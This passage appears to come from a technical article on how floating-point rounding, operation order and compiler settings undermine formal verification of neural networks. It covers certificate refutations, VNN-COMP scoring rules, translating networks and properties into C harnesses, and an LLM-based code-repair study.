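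A second search tested conditions that matter to users. It started from certified test images at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), considered only images with 8-bit pixels, and found no counterexamples. This kind of search can miss counterexamples, but the same method did find some in the next experiment.

For that experiment, Murray altered the networks' weights so that large numbers entered the calculation and then cancelled. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. In float32, however, the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the numbers cancel, and the network's outputs deviated from their real-valued counterparts about a million times more than before. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and L stayed the same. The certifier still certified 9,549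 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3.

| Altered network | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum counts. The refuted certificates are for ordinary test images, and nothing in the certifier's calculations shows that the certificates are wrong.

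Rounding alone therefore seems a small risk for an honestly trained float32 network and a radius fixed in advance, but that conclusion rests on three fairly small networks and doesn't cover every honest project. The risk is larger in shorter formats. When Murray ran the same networks in float16, counterexamples appeared at radii up to 9 × 10^−3, more than two brightness steps in a single pixel. Honest networks can also have numerical properties that cause trouble. Jia and Rinard cite reports that MIPVerify returned NaN on networks after engineers had pruned some of their weights. An overflow, as in an unguarded softmax, can ruin a result however wide the margin is.

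The problem is much worse when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat, as a company might if it needs a certificate before it can sell a product. The supplier can choose weights that make E large, and this may not show in the network's accuracy or its share of certified images. Ordinary testing may be better at detecting it. Zombori and colleagues ran two standard adversarial attacks on their backdoored classifier. One succeeded on more than 30% of images and the other on more than 90%, but both missed a more elaborate version of the backdoor.

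### Verifying with a safety margin

One possible remedy is to prove a little more than necessary, either by verifying a larger input region or by requiring the bound b to exceed some threshold T instead of zero. The second method is sound whenever T is at least E + v, but choosing such a T requires knowing E and v.

No fixed threshold for the margin is safe without knowing how large the rounding error can be. Barring overflow and underflow, multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 1,024 multiplies every score, margin and rounding error in the output by exactly 1,024 and leaves every classification unchanged. A margin of 0.00001 that failed a threshold of 0.001 becomes 0.01024 and passes, although it is no larger relative to the rounding error.

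Enlarging the region helps if the margin falls steadily towards the edge, because the smaller region then excludes the lowest values. It doesn't help if the margin is flat. For example, if two scores near 10 differ by one ten-billionth throughout the input space, the network is robust over the reals at every radius. But float32 numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, so the program may compute a tie or put the wrong class first.

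Jin and colleagues considered subtracting a constant from the certified radius but rejected the idea because the overestimate depends on the number of input features and operations. They could still attack some models after subtracting 0.1. Jia and Rinard warn that a verifier's acceptance of ε = 0.1 does not justify claiming robustness at ε = 0.09999. Using a larger L in Murray's certifier does not work either, because L · ε approaches zero as two inputs get closer, but rounding can move the output by a fixed amount no matter how close they are.

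A margin becomes a guarantee once it is paired with a proven bound on the rounding error for that network, region and way of running it. Murray's newer certifier subtracts such a bound from the margin, and it rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. An engineer who only wants a warning can run a network on test data in both float32 and float64 and compare the scores. This comparison would very likely have exposed Murray's altered networks, whose errors had grown a millionfold, but it measures E only on the inputs tried.

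Jia and Rinard also describe a way to make the program compute the same function as the verifier. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every activation is a multiple of another, each exact sum of products is a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. If that product is more than twice the worst possible rounding error, the program can recover the exact value by rounding each computed sum to the nearest multiple. A very loose bound on the error is enough. The drawback is that the network is coarser, and as of 2020 there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

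### Tolerance in the verification competition

A counterexample may work on one machine and fail on another, so VNN-COMP needs a rule for which counterexamples are valid. That rule affects the scores, because the organisers usually don't know the true answer and count a "safe" verdict as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

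In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on the evaluation machine, which they had not seen in earlier years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results under two rules, one requiring an exact violation and the other allowing a tolerance of 10^−6. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 to 495, because more counterexamples were accepted against properties that other tools had declared "safe". Of the 433 additional errors, 382 belonged to SobolBox, which infers safety from sampled outputs and does not claim to prove it. The other 51 belonged to NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

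Some of those verdicts may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues explain in the 2026 report that a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can count against tools that reported "safe". If the output violates the property only within an absolute tolerance of 10^−4, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools lose none.

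This is a sensible compromise for a contest, and it stops a loose tolerance from discrediting a valid proof. But the judge is also a floating-point program, so a verifier can still prove a property of f correctly and lose 150 points if rounding in ONNX Runtime gives the opposite result. Another weakness is that the tolerance is fixed at 10^−4, so how strict it is depends on the scale of a network's scores. The 2026 error counts are weak evidence about rounding, because 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples came from Agate, whose developer blames a late bug in the code that processes its counterexamples.

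According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 of the format in which the competition states its problems gave users no way to specify which kind of numbers a verifier should reason about. In version 2.0, each input and output has a declared type, such as float32, and the standard also defines a real-valued reading of the same queries. In 2026, every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a version in the new format. Users can now specify whether a query concerns real or floating-point numbers, but ONNX still has no formal semantics, so the order of additions remains unspecified.

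## How the order and precision of operations change the result

The order of additions matters because a floating-point program rounds after each one, and the amount it loses depends on the size of the running total. In float64, the 64-bit format with 53 significant bits, adding 1 to 2^53 leaves it unchanged, just as adding 1 to 2^24 does in float32. As a result,

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

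Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't change the result, but the total can depend on which numbers the program adds together first. There are more than 34 million ways to group ten numbers. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, added the numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 10^−10 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program returned 102 different results, all within 10^−16 of zero.

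Precision matters too, as in the earlier example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64.

Each output of an affine layer is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. ONNX deliberately does not fix their order, so one network file describes many programs. The specification doesn't require any particular implementation method, so a platform may interpret the file, translate it into code or run it in dedicated hardware. This suits an exchange format, since a fixed order would stop each platform from using its fastest method. Cordeiro and colleagues note that compilers such as XLA pick an algorithm according to the computational load, which the file cannot record.

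The SONNX working group is developing a stricter, safety-related version of ONNX. Jenn (2026), in *SONNX*, presents it as an answer to the format's limits in certification. Critical Software, a company in the group, says the aim is to give every operator a precise formal meaning. Such definitions will be enough for floating-point results only if they also fix the order of operations or limit the error, because a definition of matrix multiplication over the reals allows any order.

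### What decides the order in practice

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms (64 CPUs and 11 GPUs), all using TensorFlow 2.5.0. Given the same network and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different output vectors.

Each CPU platform produced the same result on every run, but results differed between platforms. The main cause appears to be the width of the processor's SIMD instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. A processor that adds eight float32 numbers at a time keeps eight running totals and combines them at the end, while one that adds sixteen at a time keeps sixteen. The number of cores also matters, because the program divides the work among them, and a core's share can become too small for the widest instructions.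 Across nine generations of Intel and AMD processors, Schlögl and colleagues found five different outputs with two cores but three with 16 or more.

On GPUs, results varied mainly because of the choice of algorithm for convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. TensorFlow timed each available algorithm once, just before the first run, and used the fastest. Other work on the machine could change which algorithm was fastest, so the same GPU could give different answers on different occasions. One Nvidia P100 ran the same network on the same input 33 times, used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. Besides reordering sums, some of these algorithms, such as Winograd, transform the inputs and the filter first, so they round different intermediate numbers.

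The number format also affected how much the platforms disagreed. On 14 CPU platforms, one network gave nine different outputs in float32, four in float64 and three in float16. Float16's coarser precision rounded many of the differences away, but it was hard to predict which platforms would then agree.

More recent measurements suggest that results on a single GPU are now mostly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. But the result for one row changed when the GPU processed it with 2,047 others instead of alone. In an example with heavy cancellation, the largest change was 1,669, about a thousandth of the largest output. This happens because a few rows give the GPU too little work for all its cores, so the library divides each long sum among several of them. On a shared server, the number of inputs processed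 together (the batch size) depends on how many other people are using it. A user who sends the same request twice can therefore get different answers, even though each calculation is repeatable.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested language models on Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs agreed in every bit once the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs were all fixed. Updating Nvidia's CUDA toolkit from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed one model's intermediate values by 1 to 5%.

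Cankaya found one source of true randomness, atomic addition, in which each group of threads adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) treats such a sum as equivalent to adding the terms in a random order. Atomic additions have become rare in software that runs language models, but *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) examines one in code for the small sets of extra weights that customise a model.

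If the order of operations is fixed but unknown, an engineer can find it out and model it. Cankaya did something close to this with a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts a GPU's rounding. In one test, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values in part of a language model. It needed a 4-gigabyte table of the results of a single GPU instruction, which approximates the exponential. If the order is random, a proof has to cover every order that can occur.

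The same matrix product can give different results on different GPU models. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed seven matrix products, nominally in float32, on three Nvidia models. No product had the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs gave different results for a product, at least 88% of the outputs differed, though by no more than five millionths of the output scale. When the researchers replaced the library's routines with their own, which choose the order of operations from the matrix dimensions alone, all seven products matched on all three GPUs.

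They had to avoid the GPUs' tensor cores, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication. Code that declares its numbers as float32 may run on these circuits in a format called TF32, which keeps only 10 of the 23 fraction bits of each input. Tensor cores also cut off surplus bits instead of rounding to nearest, and Nvidia does not document the details. The floating-point arithmetic built into SMT solvers follows IEEE 754 and adjusts every intermediate sum to the standard form, which tensor cores do not do, so *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) builds its own model of the addition from individual bits.

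These differences rarely change a classifier's decision. Schlögl and colleagues saw few changes of class on natural images. Generated text is more sensitive, because one changed word affects all the words after it. Cooper and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations in bfloat16. An engineer who relies on a safety margin has to bound the rounding error for every order of operations the deployment can use, not just the one on the test machine.

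### Bounds that hold for one order and fail for another

Szász and colleagues use this to argue against verifiers that already handle their own rounding correctly. They define the deployed network as the function f together with an environment, which includes the number format, the hardware and every order of operations that may occur. If several orders may occur, an input has a set of possible outputs, and a property holds only if every output in the set satisfies it.

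Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which can produce a bound that is correct for f but misses some of these outputs. The verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so its interval for a sum always contains the exact result. The interval also contains the program's sum if the program adds in the same order and at the same precision as the verifier. This is because, at each step, if both of the program's operands lie in their intervals, their rounded sum must lie in the new interval.

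A verifier's guarantee can fail if the program performs its operations in a different order from the one the verifier assumed. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 in float64. Under the default rounding mode, adding the 1s to 2^53 one at a time gives 2^53, because each 1 is lost to rounding, while adding the 1s together first gives 2^53 + 2.

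| Order | Result in the program | Interval in the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

In the second row every addition is exact, so the interval contains only the real-valued sum. But it excludes 2^53, which a program returns if it starts with the large number.

No simple rule identifies the order of addition that gives the lowest result, so a verifier can't avoid the problem by always using that order. In the table, starting with the largest number gives the lowest result. But with 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, starting with the largest number gives 2^53 + 6, while starting with the small numbers gives 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding an order that gives an extreme result is NP-hard in general.

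Some verifiers, including DeepPoly and DeepZ, widen each interval to allow for rounding. This helps but does not restore the guarantee, because the program may add numbers in a different order from the verifier. For example, when summing 2^53 and nine ones, a verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound above 2^53 even after widening. A program that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 2^53, which is below that bound.

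To test real tools, the researchers altered an MNIST classifier so that the result of a small sum determined whether it answered normally or gave wrong classes. The accuracy of one altered network depended entirely on where it ran:

| Library and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
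| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

They then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed a test if it certified none of the images. All ten failed the precision test, which uses 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 and causes wrong answers at a precision other than the verifier's own. All ten also failed the hardest of three order tests, in which only a few orders cause wrong answers. In failed runs, the verifiers typically certified 94 to 97 images, about as many as for the unaltered classifier. All ten passed the easiest order test, which uses the network in the table, because bounds computed from left to right happen to include the bad result.

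These networks are artificial, and the researchers concede that the very large weights make them easy to spot. The failure on the hardest order test is also partly hypothetical, since none of the eight environments they tried triggered the wrong answers. An engineer who knows which order will be used could reasonably object that a verifier need not cover the others. The precision test is harder to dismiss because float32 and float64 are both in everyday use, and the verifiers did not account for which one the network would run in, even though the engineer usually knows.

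Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the environment, preferably a fixed order of operations it can follow step by step. Szász has since announced verifiers designed to cover reordering. Another solution is to make the order irrelevant. *CertiSum* (2026) describes exact accumulation, in which the program keeps the running total in a register wide enough to hold it exactly, and rounds only once, at the end. Every order then gives the same result, provided the terms are the same.

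### What C source settles and what the compiler can change

Translating an ONNX file into plain C settles most of these questions. In C, `a + b + c` means `(a + b) + c`, a loop adds its terms in order, and the standard does not allow a compiler to regroup floating-point additions for speed. A single-threaded program for a microcontroller also doesn't time convolution algorithms to choose one or batch inputs from different users. But the compiler can still change the arithmetic in three main ways.

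The compiler can reorder operations if the user allows it. GCC's `-ffast-math` option, which `-Ofast` also turns on, lets the compiler split one sum into several running totals, as on the CPUs that Schlögl and colleagues tested. The option also makes the compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur. The compiler may then delete a check such as `isnan(y)`, so the machine code can lack a fallback that was written in the source to protect an aircraft from a NaN.

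A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c in a single instruction and rounds only once. It is usually more accurate than a separate multiplication and addition, but it can invalidate a proof. For example, a program might compute `sqrtf(x*x - y*y)`, where x is at least y and neither is negative. If it rounds both squares, it never takes the square root of a negative number for inputs of moderate size, because rounding preserves order. But if the compiler fuses the first multiplication with the subtraction, the program subtracts the rounded square of y from the exact square of x. When x and y both equal 1 + 5 × 2^−14, whose square rounds up in float32, the difference is about −2.6 × 10^−8, and the square root returns NaN.

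GCC fuses multiplications and additions by default unless the user selects a strict ISO C mode. Every 64-bit ARM processor has a fused multiply-add instruction, but generic code for 64-bit Intel processors does not use one, so the same source can behave differently on the two under default options. Fusion can also cross function boundaries in the source. Cankaya found that Nvidia's compiler had combined a multiplication in one inlined function with an addition in another.

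The C standard also lets an implementation evaluate expressions at higher precision than their declared type, as the older Intel unit does. The extra precision can remove a fault that occurs in float32. In the SoftSign example from Manino and colleagues, the output fell at x = 15 + 3 × 2^−20 because float32 had rounded 1 + x up. If the compiler keeps that sum in float64, the sum is exact and the output does not fall. A verifier that assumes float32 throughout would then report a counterexample that does not occur in the compiled program. In other code, the extra precision could invalidate a proof.

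A source-level proof therefore applies to the binary only if the proof and the binary agree on the following points. The settings on the right match a proof that assumes plain float32 arithmetic, with one rounding per operation.

| What to fix | Matching setting |
|---|---|
| Regrouping and deletion of NaN checks | no `-ffast-math`, `-Ofast` or equivalent |
| Fused multiply-add | off, in GCC with `-ffp-contract=off` |
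| Precision of intermediate results | the declared type, which C reports as `FLT_EVAL_METHOD` equal to 0 |
| Processor state | round to nearest, ties to even; no replacing of subnormals with zero |
| Maths library | the exact version whose behaviour the proof assumes |
| Parallel execution | one thread, or a fixed order for combining partial sums |

These settings don't have to be the strictest available. An engineer who wants the speed of fused multiply-add can write it into the source as `fmaf` and verify that program. The weights in the verified source and the product must also match bit for bit.

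The proof still depends on the compiler being free of bugs. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, removes most of that risk, including for floating-point code. With any other compiler, the engineer has to either trust it or inspect the machine code, and inspect it again after each update.

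## Writing a network and its specification as a C program

A software verifier needs a complete C program that contains the network, its weights and the property. Converters can write the network part, but an engineer or a short script has to add the property.

### From model file to C

Consider a network small enough to print, with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. It computes the distance between its inputs:

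h₀ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

y = h₀ + h₁ = |x₀ − x₁|

The model file lists two affine layers with a ReLU between them. A converter would turn it into C code along these lines:

```c
static const float W1[2][2] = {{1.0f, -1.0f}, {-1.0f, 1.0f}};
static const float b1[2] = {0.0f, 0.0f};
static const float W2[2] = {1.0f, 1.0f};
static const float b2 = 0.0f;

void network(const float x[2], float y[1]) {
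    float h[2];
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float sum = b1[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
            sum += W1[i][j] * x[j];
        h[i] = fmaxf(sum, 0.0f);
    }
    y[0] = b2;
    for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
        y[0] += W2[j] * h[j];
}
```

In the C program, the weights are constant arrays and the layers are loops. Unlike the model file, the program also specifies that each sum starts from the bias and adds its terms from left to right, and that the ReLU uses `fmaxf`.

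The converter onnx2c produces code of this kind from ONNX files. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, it generates a single C file that reserves its buffers at compile time, uses no dynamic memory and needs only C's maths library. Another converter, keras2c, handles networks built with Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface. Conlin, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Keras2c*, follow Keras in treating each layer as a function and run the network by calling these functions in turn. The generated code therefore also needs a library of layer functions. In NeuroCodeBench 2.0, Manino and colleagues used onnx2c for four of the six groups of whole networks and keras2c for the other two.

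The weights have to be in the source code for the verifier to use them. keras2c puts them there by default, but it has an option that saves large arrays to separate files, which the program loads when it runs. A newer generator from emmtrix can also keep large weight arrays in a separate file, and has a setting that forces all weights into the source as constants. The constants also need enough digits to recover the weights exactly, and nine significant digits are enough for any float32 number. Files in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 have 20 digits after the decimal point, which is enough unless a weight is smaller than about 10^−12 in magnitude.

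The verifier analyses the C file that the converter wrote, so a bug in the converter does not invalidate the proof if the product runs that same file. But the bug may mean that accuracy figures measured on the original model do not apply to the C program, so the engineer should compare the model and the program on test data.

### The harness

The harness is a small `main` function that supplies the inputs, assumes the precondition and checks the postcondition. It uses three functions defined by SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* gives these definitions for the first two:

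`__VERIFIER_nondet_float()` returns an arbitrary float32 value. The verifier has to consider all of them, including the infinities and NaN.

`__VERIFIER_assume(c)` does nothing if the condition c is true and loops forever if it is false. An execution in that loop never reaches the rest of the program, so it can't violate the property there.

The third function, `reach_error()`, marks a violation. For the neural network programs, SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* gives the specification as

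CHECK( init(main()), LTL(G ! call(reach_error())) )

The G stands for "globally", and the formula means that no execution starting from `main` ever calls `reach_error`. The verdict "safe" is a claim that this formula is true.

Here is a harness for the property that the ReLU of a non-positive number is zero, adapted from an example by Manino and colleagues:

```c
#include <math.h>

float __VERIFIER_nondet_float(void);
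void __VERIFIER_assume(_Bool condition);
void reach_error(void);

float relu(float x) { return fmaxf(x, 0.0f); }

int main(void) {
    float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(islessequal(x, 0.0f));   /* precondition */
    float y = relu(x);
    if (y != 0.0f)                             /* postcondition violated */
        reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

If x is −3, the assumption holds, `relu` returns 0 and the program ends normally. If x is 2, the program never gets past the assumption. The same happens if x is NaN, because `islessequal`, like `<=`, returns false for NaN. Minus infinity satisfies the assumption, and its ReLU is 0 as required. If x is negative zero, `fmaxf` may return positive or negative zero, but C treats the two as equal. The program is therefore safe.

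The position of an assumption matters. If the engineer wrote `__VERIFIER_assume(isfinite(y))` after the call to `relu`, the verifier would ignore every execution in which the output overflowed, and the engineer probably wants to know about those executions.

### Translating a VNN-LIB property

VNN-LIB, the format for neural network properties, keeps the property in a separate file from the network. Roy and colleagues define a query as satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true at once. A query that checks safety therefore has to describe a violation. For the small network, suppose the engineer wants to prove that the output is at most 1 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. Without its version line, the query in VNN-LIB 2.0 is

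```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
```

The last line is the negation of what the engineer wants to prove. A literal translation into C is

```c
int main(void) {
    float x[2], y[1];
    x[0] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    x[1] = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
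    __VERIFIER_assume(x[0] >= 0.0f && x[0] <= 1.0f);
    __VERIFIER_assume(x[1] >= 0.0f && x[1] <= 1.0f);
    network(x, y);
    if (y[0] > 1.0f)
        reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

| VNN-LIB | C harness |
|---|---|
| Input declaration | variables filled by `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()` |
| Assertions about inputs only | `__VERIFIER_assume` before the network runs |
| Assertions that involve outputs | one `if` condition, joined by `&&`, that guards `reach_error()` |
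| Satisfiable | unsafe |
| Unsatisfiable | safe |

This program is safe in float32 as well as over the reals. The difference between the inputs is never more than 1, and rounding can't push it past 1 because 1 is a float32 number. One of the two hidden neurons is always zero, so the final addition is exact.

Translating a network and its specification into C does not always preserve the verifier's verdict. When Manino and colleagues converted two sets of problems from VNN-COMP 2022, they reproduced a violation for 206 of the 208 properties that verifiers had declared unsafe. One of the two exceptions is the property with five spurious counterexamples described earlier. The other is a property of a network that models an oscillator, for which all six counterexamples failed. "Safe" verdicts are harder to confirm in the C version because they come with no input to run.

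### One file for a fixed host

SV-COMP requires the whole program to be in one source file. This is inconvenient for a benchmark in which dozens of properties may concern the same network, so Manino and colleagues store the harnesses, networks, numerical libraries and function declarations separately. A build script then combines the pieces needed for each property. They call this step "amalgamation", a term from SQLite, a database whose developers distribute it as a single C file.

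Next, the researchers run GCC's preprocessor, which copies in the standard headers and expands macros such as `islessequal`. Some of the output depends on the machine. For example, `long` has 32 bits on a typical 32-bit system but 64 bits on 64-bit Linux. Preprocessing on one chosen system writes that system's definitions into the file, and a small accompanying file specifies the word size for the verifier. The researchers also remove annotations in GCC's headers that other tools may not support. Finally, they compile the file with dummy versions of the three verifier functions to check that it is still valid C.

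Preprocessing does not fix the compiler's floating-point settings, which still have to match the verifier's assumptions.

SV-COMP also bans undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for operations, such as writing past the end of an array, after which a program may do anything. A verdict about the source code then means little. Declaring `float x;` without giving it a value is a mistaken way to represent an arbitrary float, because reading such a variable can be undefined behaviour, and a compiler may act as if it had different values at different points. `__VERIFIER_nondet_float()` avoids this by returning a single definite value. According to Manino and colleagues, checking for undefined behaviour takes manual inspection, while a compiler can check that the file is self-contained.

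### Specifications that pass for the wrong reason

The literal translation above misses NaNs. If the output is NaN, `y[0] > 1.0f` is false and the program does not call `reach_error`. Negating the comparison gives a condition that is equivalent over the reals but not in C:

| Assertion | y = 0.5 | y = 2 | y = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y <= 1.0f` | holds | fails | fails |
| `!(y > 1.0f)` | holds | fails | holds |

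The unguarded softmax returns NaN as its first probability for the scores (100, 0). If the harness asserts `!(p > 1.0f)` for each probability p, a sound verifier can correctly report "safe", because the program never returns a number greater than 1. Asserting `p <= 1.0f` instead reveals the fault, because that comparison is false when p is NaN.

A VNN-LIB query describes the violation, so translating it line by line tends to produce the weaker assertion. An example file from NeuroCodeBench 2.0 asserts `!(t2[0][0] >= 1.0f && t2[0][1] <= 0.0f)`, which passes if either value is NaN. This is harmless there because the inputs are between 0 and 1 and the weights are small whole numbers, so no NaN can arise. In the small network's harness, the fix is to write `if (!(y[0] <= 1.0f))`, which also catches NaN. If VNN-LIB 2.0's comparisons follow IEEE 754, a query can do the same by adding `(!= Y[0]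 Y[0])` as an alternative violation, because NaN is the only value that differs from itself.

A harness can also have the opposite problem and report special values nobody cares about. SoftSign returns NaN for an infinite input because it divides infinity by infinity. Manino and colleagues therefore exclude NaN and infinity from the inputs when they test whether SoftSign ever decreases. Otherwise, a verifier could return "unsafe" with infinity as the counterexample and never find the subtler fault near 15.

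An empty precondition is worse than an assertion that misses NaN, because it makes every program trivially safe. If a harness assumes `x >= 1.2f && x <= 0.3f`, no number satisfies both conditions, so every execution loops forever at the assumption and the network never runs. The verifier correctly reports "safe", but the result is no evidence that the network behaves as intended.

This happened in the first version of NeuroCodeBench. Two files about landing a spacecraft on the moon had lost the exponents of some constants in their preconditions, as if 1.2e-05 had become 1.2, which left no valid inputs. One file's expected verdict was "unsafe", so a sound verifier would have lost 32 points under SV-COMP's rules for correctly answering "safe". The other's was "safe", so every sound verifier that finished would have returned the expected verdict, and the scores would not have revealed the error.

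Two more files, for the logistic function and tanh, had a reversed inequality in the postcondition. This would turn an upper bound such as tanh(x) ≤ 1 into tanh(x) ≥ 1, which is false for most inputs. Such mistakes are easier to notice because the verifier returns a counterexample that looks normal. Five other files passed an integer to a comparison macro for floating-point numbers.

SV-COMP participants found these nine faulty files while preparing the 2024 competition, and the researchers found a tenth, whose expected verdict was wrong. Ten is a low number for 607 properties, but the researchers are specialists and many tool developers examined their files. An engineer who writes a harness for one product usually has no such reviewers.

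To test for an empty precondition, the engineer can replace the final check with an unconditional call to `reach_error()` and rerun the verifier. It should now report "unsafe" and give an input that satisfies the precondition. If it reports "safe", either no input satisfies the precondition or the network code never finishes.

Decimal constants can also change a precondition slightly. In C, `0.1` is a 64-bit number and `0.1f` is a 32-bit number. The 32-bit number is slightly larger, so `x <= 0.1` excludes the float32 number nearest to 0.1, while `x <= 0.1f` includes it. A proof that assumes `x <= 0.1` does not cover a sensor reading that the program stores as `0.1f`.

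### Checks on the code itself

A C program can fail in ways that have no counterpart in f. If the inner loop of the small network ran while `j <= 2` instead of `j < 2`, it would read `x[2]`, which does not exist. On many machines the program would continue with whatever number was stored there. If that number were zero, every output would be correct, and testing would not reveal the fault.

A verifier can look for such errors without any instructions in the harness. It inserts an assertion before each array access that the index is within bounds, then tries to prove it like any other assertion. SV-COMP defines three basic memory-safety properties: the program never reads or writes through an invalid pointer, never makes an invalid call to `free`, and never loses every pointer to memory it hasn't freed. The last two matter little for code generated by onnx2c, because that code allocates no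 memory while it runs.

SV-COMP's "no overflow" property applies only to signed integers, so a float32 result that becomes infinity does not violate it. Some verifiers have separate options for floating-point faults. CBMC, for example, can insert an assertion that an operation does not produce a NaN or overflow to infinity. Such assertions can find faults that are no longer visible in the output. If both inputs of the small network are infinite, each hidden sum is infinity minus infinity, which is NaN. `fmaxf` turns both NaNs into zeros, and the network returns 0. An assertion inserted after the subtraction can detect the NaN, but an assertion about y can't.

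Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024), in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, tested how well a verifier finds memory errors in neural network code, and whether a language model can repair them. They started with 505 C programs based on NeuroCodeBench and removed the original preconditions and postconditions. They then used a tool called Mull to make small changes to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. This produced 81,129 variants, some of which may be duplicates.

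The researchers ran the software verifier ESBMC on 25,952 of the variants, with a limit of 300 seconds each. It classified many as safe or unsafe but left a sizeable share undecided. They concluded that verifiers find memory errors in such code fairly easily but have difficulty with properties of a network's outputs. A likely reason is that the array indices in this code depend mostly on loop counters, so ESBMC can often ignore the floating-point arithmetic. Since the faults were planted, the results do not show how often onnx2c or keras2c produces them.

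They used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the repairs, with 144 different prompts and 100 faulty programs per prompt. Whole programs were often too long for the model, so the prompts contained either a window of code around the fault or only the faulty line. About 1% of the repairs compiled when the prompt contained the longer window, compared with around half when it contained a single line. A repair counted as successful if ESBMC then found the program free of memory errors, and the best prompt achieved this in about 18% of cases. That prompt told the model to act as an "automated code repair tool", but telling it to act as a dog worked about as well on average.

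Charalambous and colleagues also state that including ESBMC's error report made the repairs worse, although their figures for single lines are more favourable. With the report placed before the code, fewer repairs compiled (42% instead of 55%), but more succeeded (9.6% instead of 5.3%). In a second experiment, the model could retry after each failure with access to its earlier attempts, which raised the best success rate to about 25%. There was little benefit after the third attempt.

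Both top rates are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of many settings and tested each on only 100 programs. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also long out of date, so the figures indicate little about current models. A more lasting problem is that ESBMC checked only memory safety, since the original postconditions were gone, so a repair could count as successful even if it changed what the network computes. For instance, replacing the faulty `j <= 2` with `j < 1` removes the memory error but also drops the second input from the computation. The verifier would also have to check a property of the outputs to catch such a repair.

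## How software verifiers reason about floating-point code

A software verifier has to decide whether any input to a harness leads to `reach_error()`. Two float32 numbers already have 2^64 combinations, so the verifier usually can't try every input and has to reason about many at once. For generated network code, the most direct way to do this is bounded model checking, which turns the whole program into one logical formula.

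### Bounded model checking on the SoftSign program

Manino and colleagues' SoftSign program checks that a larger input never gives a smaller output. As a harness it looks like this:

```c
float softsign(float x) { return x / (fabsf(x) + 1.0f); }

int main(void) {
    float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(isfinite(x1) && isfinite(x2));
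    __VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= x1);
    if (!(softsign(x2) >= softsign(x1)))
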